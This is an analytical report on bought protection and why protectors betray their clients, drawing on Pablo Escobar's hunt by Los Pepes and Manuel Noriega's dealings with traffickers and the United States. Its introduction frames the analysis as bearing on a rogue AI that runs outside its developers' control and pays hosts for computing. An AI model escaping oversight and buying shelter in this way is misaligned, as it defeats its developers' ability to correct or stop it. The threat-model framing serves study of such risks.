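# When Protectors Give Up Their Clients to States: Escobar, Noriega, the Kokang Families and What They Suggest About a Rogue AI

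## What bought protection is and when a protector gains by ending it

People whom a state or a rival wants to capture often pay someone powerful to keep them safe. Traffickers pay police chiefs, fugitives pay militias, and armed groups give governments money or political support in return for being left alone. But a protector can also hand over the people it shelters. Former partners of Pablo Escobar, the Colombian cocaine trafficker, helped to hunt him down, and Myanmar's authorities surrendered the crime families of Kokang, a region on the Chinese border, to China.

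In this report, a *protector* is a person, armed group or government that shields a *client* from arrest or attack in return for money, services or political support. The *buyer* is the state or rival that offers the protector rewards or threatens penalties to get the client. *Selling out* means handing over, expelling, killing or informing on a client for a reward or to escape a penalty.

*Bought protection* is protection that rests mainly on what the client provides. Protection often has other grounds. A family may hide a cousin out of kinship, and a state may refuse extradition because its own law forbids it. In *Mafia*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (2000) borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams a list of four reasons why people cooperate, which are fear of sanctions, economic interest, values and personal bonds. Bought protection depends mainly on the first two. The definition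 includes "mainly" because real arrangements are mixed. Gambetta thinks the Sicilian mafia relies on all four reasons at once, making it impossible to tell whether people keep silent out of faith or out of fear.

The question has also come up about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs outside the control of its developers or any authorised operator and acts against their wishes. Such a system would need somebody to house and power its computers, and might pay for the service. The host's choice between keeping the AI and handing it to a state would be much like a militia's choice about a fugitive.

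### Protection as a business

The idea that protection is a commodity like any other comes mainly from Gambetta's *Sicilian Mafia* (1993), which describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. He argues that mafiosi, as mafiosi, sell nothing else. He writes that violence is "a means, not an end" and that protection is the product, in a passage quoted in *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?*, a libertarian's critical review in Mises Daily. Unlike a state with its citizens, the mafia does not owe its clients equal treatment, and its price depends on the client's wealth and position, the service he needs and the seller's whims.

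Gambetta's best illustration is a Neapolitan coachman who complained in 1863 about a horse he had just bought. It slipped on slopes, took only the roads it liked and had crashed into a flock of sheep. In earlier years a *camorrista*, the Neapolitan equivalent of a mafioso, had watched over the horse market for him and taken a tip from both buyer and seller. But the man, whom the coachman called "a great gentleman", was now in jail.

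The service was real, and the customer missed it. He also mentioned that the year before, the same protector had helped him cheat another buyer by passing off a blind horse as a sound one. Gambetta suggests that the camorrista may have gained from the occasional swindle, since it reminded everyone what happened to people without protection. A protector's reputation is mostly for being dangerous to cross, so it gives some assurance to the current client but little to anyone whose business is worth less than somebody else's.

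Officials sell protection too. Snyder and Durán Martínez (2009), in *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia*, describe rackets in which officials refrain from enforcing the law against a criminal organisation, or enforce it only against that organisation's rivals, in return for a share of the profits. In Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which dominated the country's politics for most of the twentieth century, officials expected traffickers, as well as sharing their profits, to earn their protection partly by informing on competitors and supplying the police with cases that would please the United States.

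An official can sell non-enforcement only if he could plausibly enforce the law, so the protectors worth paying are those strong enough to destroy their clients. Snyder and Durán Martínez point out that traffickers facing a weak state may prefer to put up with the occasional raid and pay nobody.

They also work out what the client must pay. Let E be what an official would earn by shutting the client's organisation down, typically a single reward such as praise and a promotion. If the organisation has the market to itself, it can buy the official off with anything above E, which they write as E + 1. If there are two rival organisations, each will bid up to what it would lose by being the one driven out of business, and the price probably climbs far above E. Officials therefore like to have several clients. This should worry a client not only because it raises the price, but also because a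 protector with other clients loses less by giving up any one of them.

### No court behind the deal

A client whose protector betrays him cannot sue, as a customer could if a warehouse owner took his fees and then sold his goods to his enemy. *The Role of Judges in the Rule of Law* (2025), a lecture by Hodge, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, cites Lord Mansfield's judgment in the 1775 smuggling case *Holman v Johnson* as the classic statement of the English rule that "no court will lend its aid" to a man whose claim rests on an immoral or illegal act. Fifty years earlier, in the Highwayman's Case, a court had refused to settle accounts between partners in crime, according to the legal magazine Counsel.

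The rule has since softened. In *Patel v Mirza*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016, one man had given another £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The bets were never placed, and according to Irish Legal News' *UKSC* the court rejected the argument that illegality entitled the second man to keep the money. The decision may help someone recover money paid under an illegal bargain that fell through, but it doesn't help a fugitive who needs his protector to keep hiding him. English law is only one system, but nearly everywhere a client would have to come out of hiding to sue.

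The parties must therefore enforce the deal themselves. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, observe that corrupt bargains are unstable for this reason, prone to betrayal and fraud, and that some end with each side denouncing the other. The economics of long-term contracts offers several substitutes for a judge. One is the prospect of future profit, which a cheat forfeits. Another is a "hostage", something valuable that the injured side keeps if the other breaks its word. A good reputation can also serve, when it brings in more over the years than a single act of cheating would. Lambsdorff and Teksoz also argue that purely corrupt relationships hardly exist. The partners usually belong to the same firm or party, or do legal business together, and this legal tie secures the corrupt deal. A fugitive who arrives with cash and no local connections has little to rely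 on except his protector's interest in next year's fee.

### The protector's choice

The following inequality is an illustration made for this text, and a deliberately crude one. A protector keeps the client when

f/(1−d) − P ≥ R − L

The left side is the value of keeping the client. Here f is the yearly fee and d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the protector gives to next year's money compared with this year's. If the first fee is due now, the fees are worth f + fd + fd² + …, which adds up to f/(1−d). The protector then subtracts P, the penalty he expects for keeping the client, such as sanctions or an attack. The right side is the value of selling the client. R is the reward for delivery, and L is what the protector loses from betrayal through retaliation, exposure and lost business.

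If a protector cares only about the present (d = 0) and faces no penalty for either keeping or betraying the client, the protector keeps him when f is at least R. This is essentially Snyder and Durán Martínez's E + 1, with R in place of E. The other terms account for the future, the buyer's threats and the client's means of revenge.

The weight d combines ordinary impatience with the protector's estimate of the chance that the deal will still exist next year. That estimate can change overnight. If a protector would weigh a safe payment next year at 0.95 and thinks the deal has a 95% chance of surviving until then, his d is about 0.9. If he comes to think the chance is only 53%, his d drops to about 0.5. Snyder and Durán Martínez similarly argue that officials need long time horizons for these rackets to last, since repeated dealings build trust and constant rotation or purges prevent it.

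Suppose f = 10, P = 20, R = 30 and L = 15, all in millions of dollars. Selling the client is then always worth 30 − 15 = 15, while the value of keeping the client depends on d.

| d | Value of the fees, f/(1−d) | Keeping, after P | Selling, R − L | Choice | Reward at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 15 | keeps | 95 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 15 | keeps | 45 |
| 0.7 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 15 | sells | 28.3 |
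| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 15 | sells | 15 |

At d = 0.9, keeping the client is worth 80 and selling him is worth 15, so the protector keeps him. At d = 0.5, keeping him is worth nothing, so the protector sells even though the reward is the same. The last column shows how much a buyer would have to offer, which is more than 95 million for a confident protector (d = 0.9) and more than 15 million for a doubtful one (d = 0.5).

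A buyer can act on either side of the inequality. *Pressure* means penalties that he imposes or threatens while the protector keeps the client, and it raises P. *Outbidding* means offering more for the client than the client's continued business is worth to the protector, and it works through R. The Cali traffickers in Colombia lost their protection through something like pressure. Snyder and Durán Martínez report that the traffickers had more than 2,000 people on their payroll, including politicians and police. In 1995 a judicial investigation began into their payments to the campaign of President Ernesto Samper. Public anger and demands from the United States forced the government to crack down, and it jailed the group's leaders that year. Their first sentences were light, but Colombia extradited them to the United States in 2004 and 2005. Protecting the group had become too damaging for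 the politicians, so no rival had to offer them more than Cali was paying.

The client can try to keep the protector loyal, but most of his options are weaker than they look. He can raise the fee, but at d = 0.5 it would have to rise from 10 million a year to 17.5 million. Paying a large sum in advance does not help, since the protector keeps it whether he stays loyal or not. Snyder and Durán Martínez find the same problem in deals for exclusive protection. An official can take a premium to drive out a trafficker's rivals and then not do it, and the trafficker can stop paying the premium once the rivals are gone.

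A client can raise L, the remaining term, by keeping evidence against his protector to use if betrayed, or by having friends who will take revenge. Threats can backfire, however. Gambetta describes how the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta decided in 1983, after half his family had been murdered, to confess everything he knew. His confession brought nearly 500 suspects to trial in Palermo. Violence meant to enforce silence can give a man a reason to talk, and this probably holds for protectors too, although Buscetta was an insider and not anyone's protector. L also tends to shrink just when the client needs it, since a client who is losing men and money is less able to punish anyone.

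The inequality omits several factors. R should be the reward multiplied by the chance of collecting it, because a buyer may not pay and a raid may fail. Snyder and Durán Martínez acknowledge that their version ignores failed crackdowns, which can get an official demoted. Some protectors also care about honour or a cause they share with the client, in which case the protection was never purely bought.

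### Selling before somebody else does

This section has so far treated the protector as one man deciding alone, but a client's safety usually depends on several people, such as the commander who shelters him, the deputies who know his address and the officials who ignore his presence. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, an economic study of private enforcement, describes mafias as coalitions of enforcers. Any member of such a coalition may be able to hand the client over, but there is normally only one reward.

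Each member's d then depends on what he expects of the others. With the numbers above, a protector switches from keeping the client to selling when d falls below about 0.71. A member who would give a safe payment a weight of 0.95 reaches that point when he thinks the chance that a colleague will give the client up is about one in four each year. Doubt about his colleagues is enough to make him sell, even if his feelings about the client and the reward haven't changed.

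This is *pre-emptive betrayal*, in which a protector gives up a client because he expects someone else to do so first. If anything, the inequality understates the incentive, because it only compares selling the client today with keeping the client for good. A real protector can also wait and sell next year, which is ordinarily a reason for patience, but that option is worthless once someone else has sold first. The protector then loses both the fees and the reward, and may still be punished for having sheltered a fugitive.

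The expectations are also self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. With the same fee and the same reward, the members of the coalition can all keep the client because they trust one another, or race to sell him because they don't. Rumour is therefore a useful and inexpensive tool for a buyer. A publicly announced bounty, for instance, raises R and also tells every protector that the others have heard the offer. A client who expects betrayal may sensibly cut his payments or prepare to flee, but this lowers d again because the protector then expects the deal to end sooner.

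### Endings that are not betrayals

Protection can also end because the protector loses power. The coachman lost his protection when his camorrista went to jail. Something similar happened across Mexico. In 1985 the government closed the Federal Security Directorate, which was deeply involved in trafficking. Opposition parties began to win governorships in 1989, and a reorganisation of federal prosecutors in 1996 increased the number of officials a trafficker had to bribe. Many traffickers lost their protection although no buyer had paid to end it. Snyder and Durán Martínez base this account mainly on political history. Their one statistical test found that neighbouring Mexican states had similar homicide rates from 1981 to 1996 but not from 1997 to 2003, which would fit the break-up of a single centralised racket. They call the result tentative because there are no separate figures for drug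 killings in those years.

A protector may also rob the client instead of selling him. Protection is hard to distinguish from extortion, and *On The Economics of Organized Crime* notes that some groups sell protection against threats they create themselves. Protectors often turn to plain robbery when they expect the arrangement to end soon, which is also what leads others to sell their clients. Snyder and Durán Martínez report that Mexican officials who expected to lose their posts soon took as much as they could from each deal and gave up on lasting arrangements. A low d had made the client's future fees nearly worthless to them, but they took the money from the client instead of from a buyer.

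The source of the protector's last payment is therefore a fair first test of which kind of ending occurred, though it will not sort every case. An official can rob a client for a year and then sell him. The Cali traffickers had bribed officials in some parts of the state, and a government under scrutiny arrested the traffickers. Their fall was partly a betrayal under pressure, but it also happened because the bribed officials could no longer deliver the protection they had sold.

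## Pablo Escobar and the former partners who helped to hunt him

Pablo Escobar paid officials to leave him alone, and smaller traffickers around Medellín, the centre of his cocaine business, paid him a share of their profits for protection. The people who turned on him were mostly these traffickers, along with some old rivals. He had not hired them to protect him, but he depended on their silence because they knew much of what a protector knows, including his hiding places and the names of his men.

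### A prison he controlled

Escobar surrendered in June 1991 to the government of President César Gaviria, which had promised leniency to traffickers who gave themselves up. The deal put him in La Catedral, a jail overlooking Medellín that had a Jacuzzi, a fax machine and computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brother of Fugitive Drug Kingpin Escobar Surrenders* (1992). UCDP, a Swedish database of armed conflicts, reports that some of the guards took his orders. His surrender also ended the police hunt, and the Search Bloc, a special police unit that had been trying to catch him in 1989, broke up, according to a ruling on paramilitary crimes by the Tribunal Superior de Medellín (2013), a regional high court.

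Bribes bought only part of this safety, and much of the rest came from fear. A terrorist campaign that officials blamed on Escobar had killed more than 300 police officers in 1990. His allies had reason to be afraid too. Henry Pérez, who led a paramilitary group in Puerto Boyacá, had refused to join Escobar's war on the state. He and his father were also suspected of telling the police where Escobar was hiding. Assassins killed the father on 9 July 1991 and Henry eleven days later. The tribunal leaves open which offence was the reason, but it dates Escobar's war with the group from these deaths. Anyone tempted to betray Escobar could guess what they stood to lose, which is the L in the protector's inequality.

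### The killing of Moncada and Galeano

Gerardo Moncada and Fernando Galeano, who worked from the suburb of Itagüí, had grown rich under Escobar. They reportedly angered him by refusing to give him a bigger cut of their profits. In July 1992 he summoned them to La Catedral and had them killed. According to the Los Angeles Times, a brother of each man and 18 of their followers also died. The Tribunal Superior de Medellín says Escobar also seized their property and drug business.

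A protector can rob his clients instead of giving them up to a state, and Escobar did so violently. The people who paid him were buying safety from him as much as from anyone else. Moncada and Galeano had shared their profits with him and come when he called, but this did not save them. His threats had kept people quiet partly because those who stayed loyal could expect to live. Once loyal payers could be killed too, informing on Escobar was not much more dangerous than continuing to pay him.

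### The escape

That same month the government tried to move Escobar to a more secure prison, and he escaped with nine of his men. The US embassy in Bogotá thought the government was right to move him but had done it incompetently, and judged that corruption had been "the determining factor". The National Security Archive (2008), a research group in Washington, includes the embassy's assessment in its collection of 36 documents on the hunt, most of them declassified US files. The protection Escobar had bought inside the prison apparently still worked when the state tried to end it. Prosecutors later charged 28 guards with helping him.

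Outside, he had far less. The police re-formed the Search Bloc in September 1992. By October the Colombian and US governments were offering a total of $3.9 million for information leading to his capture, and people in Medellín's poorer districts said that Rafael, a surviving Galeano brother, had offered another $1.5 million. On 8 October Escobar's brother Roberto turned himself in, along with two men suspected of running Escobar's terrorist units. One of the two, Jhon Jairo Velásquez, indirectly acknowledged on television that they had been hiding from other criminals as well as the police. Unlike most policemen, these criminals knew Medellín's back alleys.

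### Los Pepes and Cali's money

According to the tribunal, Escobar's enemies formed Los Pepes (*Perseguidos por Pablo Escobar*, "People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar") at the end of 1992. By the start of February 1993, bombers were attacking his family in Medellín. The embassy first guessed that the bombers came from the Moncada and Galeano organisation, though it also considered rogue policemen.

The group's military chief was Fidel Castaño, a trafficker and paramilitary leader who had once worked for Escobar and was a friend of Fernando Galeano. He and his brother Carlos brought a private army. Diego Murillo, known as "Don Berna", also joined, as did the Puerto Boyacá paramilitaries. Murillo had been Galeano's bodyguard and survived Escobar's purge of Galeano's people. He later explained that Fidel Castaño chose the new name because he had promised to disband his militia after a 1991 peace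 agreement between the government and a guerrilla army, but had broken up only some of its units and given up only some of its weapons.

Los Pepes killed as many as five people a day, according to *'Tacit Support' For Tough Tactics* (2000), a chapter in the Philadelphia Inquirer's serial about the hunt. Some of the dead had done nothing except know Escobar, but others were important to him. In March 1993, by the embassy's count, the security forces killed two of his top lieutenants and Los Pepes killed two more.

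Much of the money probably came from the Cali cartel, Escobar's main competitor. State Department analysts wrote in May 1994 that the cartel had backed Los Pepes financially, and that Fidel Castaño had reportedly acted as its go-between with the Search Bloc. *'Cali cartel paid $625K to take down Pablo Escobar'* (Foget, 2014) describes a memoir in which a former wife of Gilberto Rodríguez, one of the cartel's founders, put his contribution to the hunt at $625,000. Her figure has no independent support, and the analysts' evidence is still secret. UCDP finds no tangible evidence of a link between Cali and Los Pepes, although it thinks some cooperation likely. It seems reasonable to accept that Cali paid, but not to rely on any particular sum.

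### Immunity for informers

Meanwhile, the government was making it easier for criminals to talk. On 5 February 1993 it issued Decree 264, whose text appears in *Sentencia No. C-171/93* (1993), a ruling by Colombia's Corte Constitucional. Prosecutors could now promise an informer that they would not use his statements against him. They could also drop his case, excuse him from a sentence already imposed, erase his criminal record and put him in a witness protection programme. In return he had to help prevent crimes, break up a criminal organisation, capture its members or convict those responsible.

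The court struck down the decree on 3 May (Gobierno de Colombia, *Decreto 1495 de 1993*, 1993). It objected that the decree favoured people guilty of the worst crimes over everyone else, and that prosecutors could use it to set aside final judgments. But the ruling applied only to the future. Informers kept the benefits they already had, negotiations under way could continue, and anyone who had already surrendered in the hope of a deal could still get one. Therefore, only traffickers who had come forward in the three months before the ruling could still escape a sentence and a criminal record under the decree.

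Colombians nicknamed a group of traffickers who won immunity for helping against Escobar *los doce del patíbulo*, "the twelve from the gallows", which is the Spanish title of the film *The Dirty Dozen*. Their immunity probably came from Decree 264, but the court reviewed the decree in general terms and named no beneficiaries. Its ruling shows the most that prosecutors could give, but not what each of the twelve received.

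### The police and Fidel Castaño

The best evidence about the police comes from US agents who were spying on the Colombian government while helping it. An embassy cable from August 1993 draws on intelligence sources who followed meetings between Gaviria and his security chiefs. At one meeting in April, General Miguel Antonio Gómez Padilla, the director of the national police, said he had ordered a senior intelligence officer to keep in contact with Fidel Castaño in order to collect intelligence.

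A few days later Gaviria ordered the cooperation to stop. He told the head of police intelligence, General Luis Enrique Montenegro, to "pass the word" that Los Pepes must dissolve immediately. The embassy observed that Gaviria would probably not have used a policeman to send the message unless he believed the police were in touch with the group. Los Pepes announced the next day that they were disbanding. In a letter to the chief prosecutor, Gustavo de Greiff, Escobar called the announcement a trick to get the government to stop advertising rewards for information about Los Pepes on television. He was right that the killing would go on. The letter was also his fifth offer to surrender, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Escobar Offers to Surrender if He Gets Security Guarantees*.

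At the end of July de Greiff told the US ambassador, Morris Busby, that he had enough evidence to arrest the Search Bloc's commander, Colonel Hugo Martínez, and half a dozen other police officials. Busby reported the conversation in a secret memo quoted by the Philadelphia Inquirer. De Greiff believed that policemen and Los Pepes were running joint operations, and that the leaders of Los Pepes were "calling the shots". His key witness, a prosecutor who faced corruption charges and hoped to improve his position, accused Martínez of passing on bribes from Cali. Martínez vehemently denied it. Busby added that Escobar had every reason to smear the Search Bloc, but he could also readily believe that tired policemen had been drawn to an "easy solution".

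No arrests followed. Gaviria feared that the police might not obey the order, and that a scandal would end the hunt and let Escobar win. Busby threatened to withdraw US support unless the accused officers were moved. The next day Joe Toft, who ran the US Drug Enforcement Administration's office in Bogotá, urged de Greiff to let Martínez stay. Martínez stayed, and US support continued. By this point the state depended too much on the people helping it to look closely at them.

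The National Security Archive considers it certain that the Search Bloc and Los Pepes exchanged information, but it does not know for how long or whether US officials approved. A CIA panel spent most of November 1993 investigating whether US intelligence had reached Los Pepes. The CIA has kept the panel's conclusions secret, but the panel told White House staff that the embassy's task force had no record of what it had passed to the Colombians.

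In 2013 the Medellín court went further, describing Los Pepes as an alliance of the state, paramilitaries and traffickers, with help from the DEA. As evidence of the state's role, it relied on a television interview in which General Óscar Naranjo called the group probably the most notorious mistake "we" made in the fight against Escobar. The court also cited testimony from former paramilitaries, taken between 2008 and 2012, that CIA and DEA staff had attended two meetings to plan Escobar's death. This testimony is weaker evidence than the interview, because the witnesses were recalling events from nearly twenty years earlier, in proceedings that offered demobilised fighters legal benefits.

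### Escobar's death

By his 44th birthday, on 1 December 1993, Escobar had been a fugitive for more than 16 months, and his pursuers had killed 26 of his closest collaborators. *Escobar's Dead End* (Fedarko, 1993) describes him as increasingly frightened for his family. Police had recently killed his brother-in-law, and Los Pepes had murdered his children's teacher. His wife and children fled to Germany, which sent them straight back. Escobar called a radio station to complain, then called the family's hotel in Bogotá. Within 90 minutes the Search Bloc had used US equipment to trace the calls to a house in Medellín.

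Seventeen policemen surrounded the house, where Escobar had one bodyguard with him, and shot him dead on 2 December. (The National Security Archive's introduction gives 3 December, the day the CIA panel finished its work.) In the official account, then, nobody sold his address, despite the $3.9 million reward. Los Pepes still helped a good deal by killing many of the people who could hide him and frightening him into using the telephone. One of them may also have fired the fatal shot. Murillo claimed that his own brother did, and another version credits Carlos Castaño.

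### Fear, revenge and money

The case is a poor example of outbidding, because some of the people who wanted Escobar most were spending money on the hunt. Rafael Galeano was reportedly offering a bounty, and the Cali leaders, whom Escobar had sworn to kill, were probably paying for gunmen. The official reward was also small for drug traffickers. Fedarko put the Cali cartel's income at $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day.

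Revenge explains some of Los Pepes' actions better than profit does. In July 1993 they stole a stallion from Escobar's brother and shot dead its rider and trainer. The horse was worth millions, and its breeding fee was $600,000. Three weeks later it turned up tied to a tree near Medellín, castrated but otherwise healthy.

Fear is harder to separate from revenge. Murillo had lost his employer and was a target himself, so either motive would have been enough. The dates do not settle the question, since the killings and the escape both happened in July 1992, and the rewards, the new Search Bloc and the immunity decree all followed within seven months. The membership of Los Pepes is better evidence of motive, because Galeano's bodyguard, Galeano's friend and the militia of the murdered Pérez family had all lost someone to Escobar before the state offered rewards in the autumn of 1992.

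Self-interest still mattered. Cali stood to take over Escobar's market, and Fidel Castaño hoped that his work would earn him "judicial leniency", according to the State Department's analysts. Immunity probably mattered more than the cash rewards, because a trafficker who took what he knew to the police would normally risk arrest, and the decree and the Search Bloc's tolerance removed much of that risk. Escobar had already made these people disloyal, and the state made it much easier for them to act against him.

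### What became of his hunters

Most of those who turned on Escobar prospered, at least for a time. Fidel Castaño had little time to, because he died about a month after Escobar. News of his death spread slowly, and in May 1994 the State Department was still warning that he could become "a new Escobar". Prosecutors tried four men over Los Pepes, and the courts convicted only Castaño, for promoting and financing an illegal armed group.

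Carlos Castaño later united Colombia's paramilitaries in the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, which fought the guerrillas for control of the drug trade and met little resistance from government forces. A third brother, Vicente, allegedly murdered him in 2004. The Cali leaders celebrated Escobar's death with a party and took most of the cocaine market, but the government had jailed several of them by the end of 1995.

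The policemen did well at first. Martínez became head of the judicial police in 1994, and Montenegro took over the civilian security service in 1997. Hugo Aguilar, who shot Escobar according to the official account, became a governor and later went to prison for ties to the paramilitaries. El Litoral's *El excoronel Hugo Aguilar reveló la recompensa que cobró* (2024) reports that when investigators asked about his wealth, he told them it began with a reward for killing Escobar, an explanation he had an obvious reason to give.

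Murillo, a former bodyguard, rose furthest. He commanded several paramilitary units and ran Medellín's underworld for years, until Colombia extradited him to the United States in 2008. Alsema (2024), in *Medellin's extradited crime boss wants to be peace promoter in Colombia*, reports that Murillo wrote to President Gustavo Petro in 2024 asking to take part in the country's peacebuilding, citing his "first-hand knowledge" of its conflicts.

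## Manuel Noriega as a protector who cheated and a client who was dropped

Escobar had also bought protection abroad. In the spring of 1984, after the Medellín traffickers had Colombia's justice minister murdered, he and several partners fled to Panama, where General Manuel Noriega commanded the armed forces and in practice ran the country. One of their transporters later testified that they paid Noriega $5 million for shelter. Noriega met them at a resort island and said "Welcome, muchachos, you have nothing to fear", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Noriega Aided Drug Barons, Witness Says*. Within weeks his troops raided a cocaine laboratory that the traffickers had paid to protect.

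Noriega was also a client. He gave intelligence and other help to the United States, and for years its agencies ignored his crimes. In 1988 US prosecutors charged him with drug trafficking, and in December 1989 US troops invaded Panama to seize him.

Much of the evidence comes from two official documents. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Drugs, Law Enforcement and Foreign Policy* (1989), written by Senator John Kerry's subcommittee, is fuller but relies heavily on José Blandón, Noriega's former political adviser, and Ramón Milian Rodríguez, a convicted money launderer who had failed a lie-detector test. Marshall points out in *Operation Just Cause's Unjust Aftermath*, a sceptical history, that prosecutors thought neither man credible enough to put on the stand. Kravitch's appeals court opinion upholding Noriega's convictions, *United States v. Noriega* (1997), is more cautious and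 sets out only what the jury could reasonably have found.

### What the traffickers bought

Floyd Carlton, Noriega's personal pilot, told the Senate that Escobar first offered Noriega $30,000 to $40,000 for each planeload of cocaine. Noriega wanted $100,000 in advance and got it. The next three flights cost the traffickers $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000. Noriega could charge this much partly because he controlled customs, immigration, civil aviation and the attorney general's office, so a trafficker who had paid him had few other officials to fear. Some traffickers apparently did without him. A former head of the DEA's financial operations told Marshall that the Colombian transporters he spoke to regarded Noriega as an unnecessary expense.

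Estimates of Noriega's total income from drugs differ widely. Milian Rodríguez said he had personally paid him between $320 million and $350 million by 1983. The Miami indictment alleged at least $4.6 million. Kravitch reports that investigators traced more than $23 million to Noriega in banks outside Panama, and that other income and interest accounted for only $6 million to $10 million of that. The jury could therefore infer that he had taken large bribes, though the unexplained money was far less than the amount Milian Rodríguez claimed.

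### The Darién raid

The laboratory was in Darién, the Panamanian province next to Colombia, and the traffickers had paid $4 million or $5 million to protect it. In May 1984 Panamanian troops seized the equipment and arrested 23 workers. According to Carlton, US drug agents had been pressing Noriega about the laboratory. Noriega was now sheltering its owners too, and feared the Americans would realise he was the traffickers' partner if he left it alone.

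On this account, Noriega partly sold out his clients under pressure, giving up their laboratory but continuing to shelter them. In terms of the protector's inequality, he acted to reduce P and badly underestimated L. Marshall quotes a smuggler's pilot who remembered Escobar's reaction as "This guy is dead. No matter what, he is dead."

Blandón told the Senate that Noriega, who was travelling abroad, learned of the plan to kill him and asked Fidel Castro for help. Blandón went to Havana on 21 or 22 June, and Castro proposed that Noriega return the $5 million and the machinery and free the prisoners. Noriega came a week later, accepted, and flew home with 25 Cuban soldiers to guard him, because about a hundred of the traffickers' people were living in Panama. His government deported the 23 workers and dropped the charges. If Blandón is right, the traffickers got their money back with no court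 to order it, because they could credibly threaten to kill the man who had cheated them.

The jury accepted much of this. It convicted Noriega of conspiring to make cocaine at Darién, and the News-Press' *Noriega returns to high-security prison, as wife pleads innocent* (1992) reports that jurors specifically found that he flew to Havana to have Castro mediate. Carlos Lehder, the traffickers' transport chief, had testified that Castro's mediation probably saved Noriega's life. But Lehder was serving life plus 135 years, and prosecutors had promised to recommend leniency.

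Castro denied mediating. Donald Winters, a former CIA station chief in Panama, testified for the defence that Noriega had told him about the trip two weeks beforehand and said it concerned the wars in El Salvador and Nicaragua. Prosecutors called this a cover story, according to the Sun Sentinel's *CIA KNEW OF NORIEGA'S '84 MEETING WITH CASTRO* (1992). If Winters and Blandón both had their dates right, Noriega was planning the trip before Blandón went to ask for Castro's help, though he could still have used the visit for both purposes.

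It is also unclear how much of the money reached Noriega. A go-between testified that the traffickers sent $4 million in wooden crates for Lieutenant Colonel Julián Melo, one of Noriega's aides. After the raid, a frightened Melo swore to the traffickers that he had passed the money on, and suggested killing Noriega. The Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says Noriega Aide Received $4-Million Payoff* (1991) adds that Noriega later expelled Melo from the military for taking the bribe. Peter Eisner, the journalist who co-wrote Noriega's memoirs, argues in Miami New Times' *Uncertain Justice* that only Melo was bribed, and cites a DEA agent who had no reason to think Noriega knew about the laboratory.

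If Eisner is right, Noriega betrayed nobody, and the traffickers had paid an aide for protection the aide couldn't deliver. But then I find it hard to see why Noriega would have released their workers. The verdict is probably correct about Noriega's part in the laboratory, but the story that Castro mediated is less certain.

### Giving other traffickers to the DEA

Noriega's officials presented the raid to the DEA as an example of his cooperation, though they had better examples. In 1985 Panama closed First Interamericas Bank, which belonged to Gilberto Rodríguez of the Cali cartel. In 1987 Panama made 40 arrests and seized $12 million in deposits as part of Operation Pisces, a large US money-laundering investigation. The DEA's administrator, John Lawn, told the Senate that Panama had granted every request his agency ever made.

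Blandón's cynical explanation was that Noriega's liaison officer with the DEA was handing over the Medellín traffickers' competitors, much as protected traffickers in Mexico informed on theirs. The closing of a Cali bank fits this account, but the bank had laundered Medellín money too, and Operation Pisces led to US charges against Escobar himself. By then Noriega may have had little Medellín business left to lose, since the cocaine shipments Kravitch described ended in 1985.

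Noriega also sold information to smugglers. Steven Kalish, an American marijuana smuggler who had paid him a $300,000 bribe, testified that Noriega's partners could tell smugglers whether their planes were on a DEA watch list.

### What the United States got from him

*NORIEGA*, a 1988 opinion piece by Powers, says US officials most wanted Panama to provide military bases and listening posts, secrets about Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and practical help for the Contras, the rebels fighting it. Noriega gave the Contras $100,000 in July 1984. By Blandón's account, Noriega also agreed to let them train in Panama after a yacht meeting with Oliver North, the White House aide who organised much of their secret support.

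In August 1986 Noriega offered, through a representative, to assassinate the Sandinista leaders if the US government would help clean up his image and lift a ban on arms sales to his forces. North replied that US law forbade assassination. North's superior, the national security adviser John Poindexter, was willing to consider sabotage, and the next month Noriega met North in London and proposed targets that included an oil refinery and an airport. This is some of the firmest evidence in the case, because the US government admitted it at North's trial.

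It is much less clear how much the Americans paid Noriega. Prosecutors offered to accept that the US Army and the CIA had paid him about $320,000, while he put the figure near $10 million. The judge allowed him to present evidence of the payments but not of the work he did for them. Noriega then presented no evidence of the payments, and later argued that no jury would believe the sum without knowing what it was for. The government replied that some of the money had gone to the Panamanian state, so Noriega would have been confessing to theft if he had claimed it as his own. Roos (2026), in *How the US Captured Manuel Noriega in 1989*, says the United States was paying him $110,000 a year in the late 1970s. Three years at that rate would exceed the prosecutors' total, so their total is probably too low. Noriega's own figure is poorly supported, since he gave the court few details that it could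 check.

Noriega benefited more from being left alone than from being paid. His name appeared in more than 80 DEA files between 1970 and 1987, but the agency opened no investigation because, it said, the reports were hearsay. Norman Bailey, who had worked for the National Security Council, said the evidence available in the early 1980s amounted to a "twenty-one cannon barrage".

Officials disagreed about why nobody acted. Admiral Daniel Murphy, who had run a federal drug task force, said the reports never reached senior policymakers. Francis McNeil, a former State Department intelligence official, thought the agencies had come to depend on Noriega for information and had become his clients. McNeil also described a meeting in November 1985 at which the CIA's director, William Casey, did not mention drugs to Noriega, because Noriega was giving valuable support in Central America. The Senate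 Foreign Relations Committee could not establish exactly who knew what, because the National Security Council kept congressional investigators away from the files.

Noriega cheated this protector too. He sold intelligence and restricted technology to Cuba, and he sold weapons to rebels fighting the US-backed government of El Salvador. The New York Review of Books quotes a former US ambassador who recalled that CIA station chiefs loved Noriega anyway, because they believed they were learning more about Cuba than the Cubans were learning about them.

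### What changed between 1985 and 1988

In September 1985 Hugo Spadafora, a doctor and former guerrilla who had publicly accused Noriega of drug trafficking, crossed into Panama from Costa Rica. Witnesses saw an agent of the armed forces with him when he left his bus, and his headless body turned up in Costa Rica the next day. When President Nicolás Ardito Barletta proposed an independent inquiry, Noriega forced him to resign. A Panamanian court convicted Noriega of the murder in his absence in 1993. Eisner interviewed the men who had been US ambassador, CIA station chief and military attaché at the time of the murder, and all three said they had seen no evidence that Noriega ordered it.

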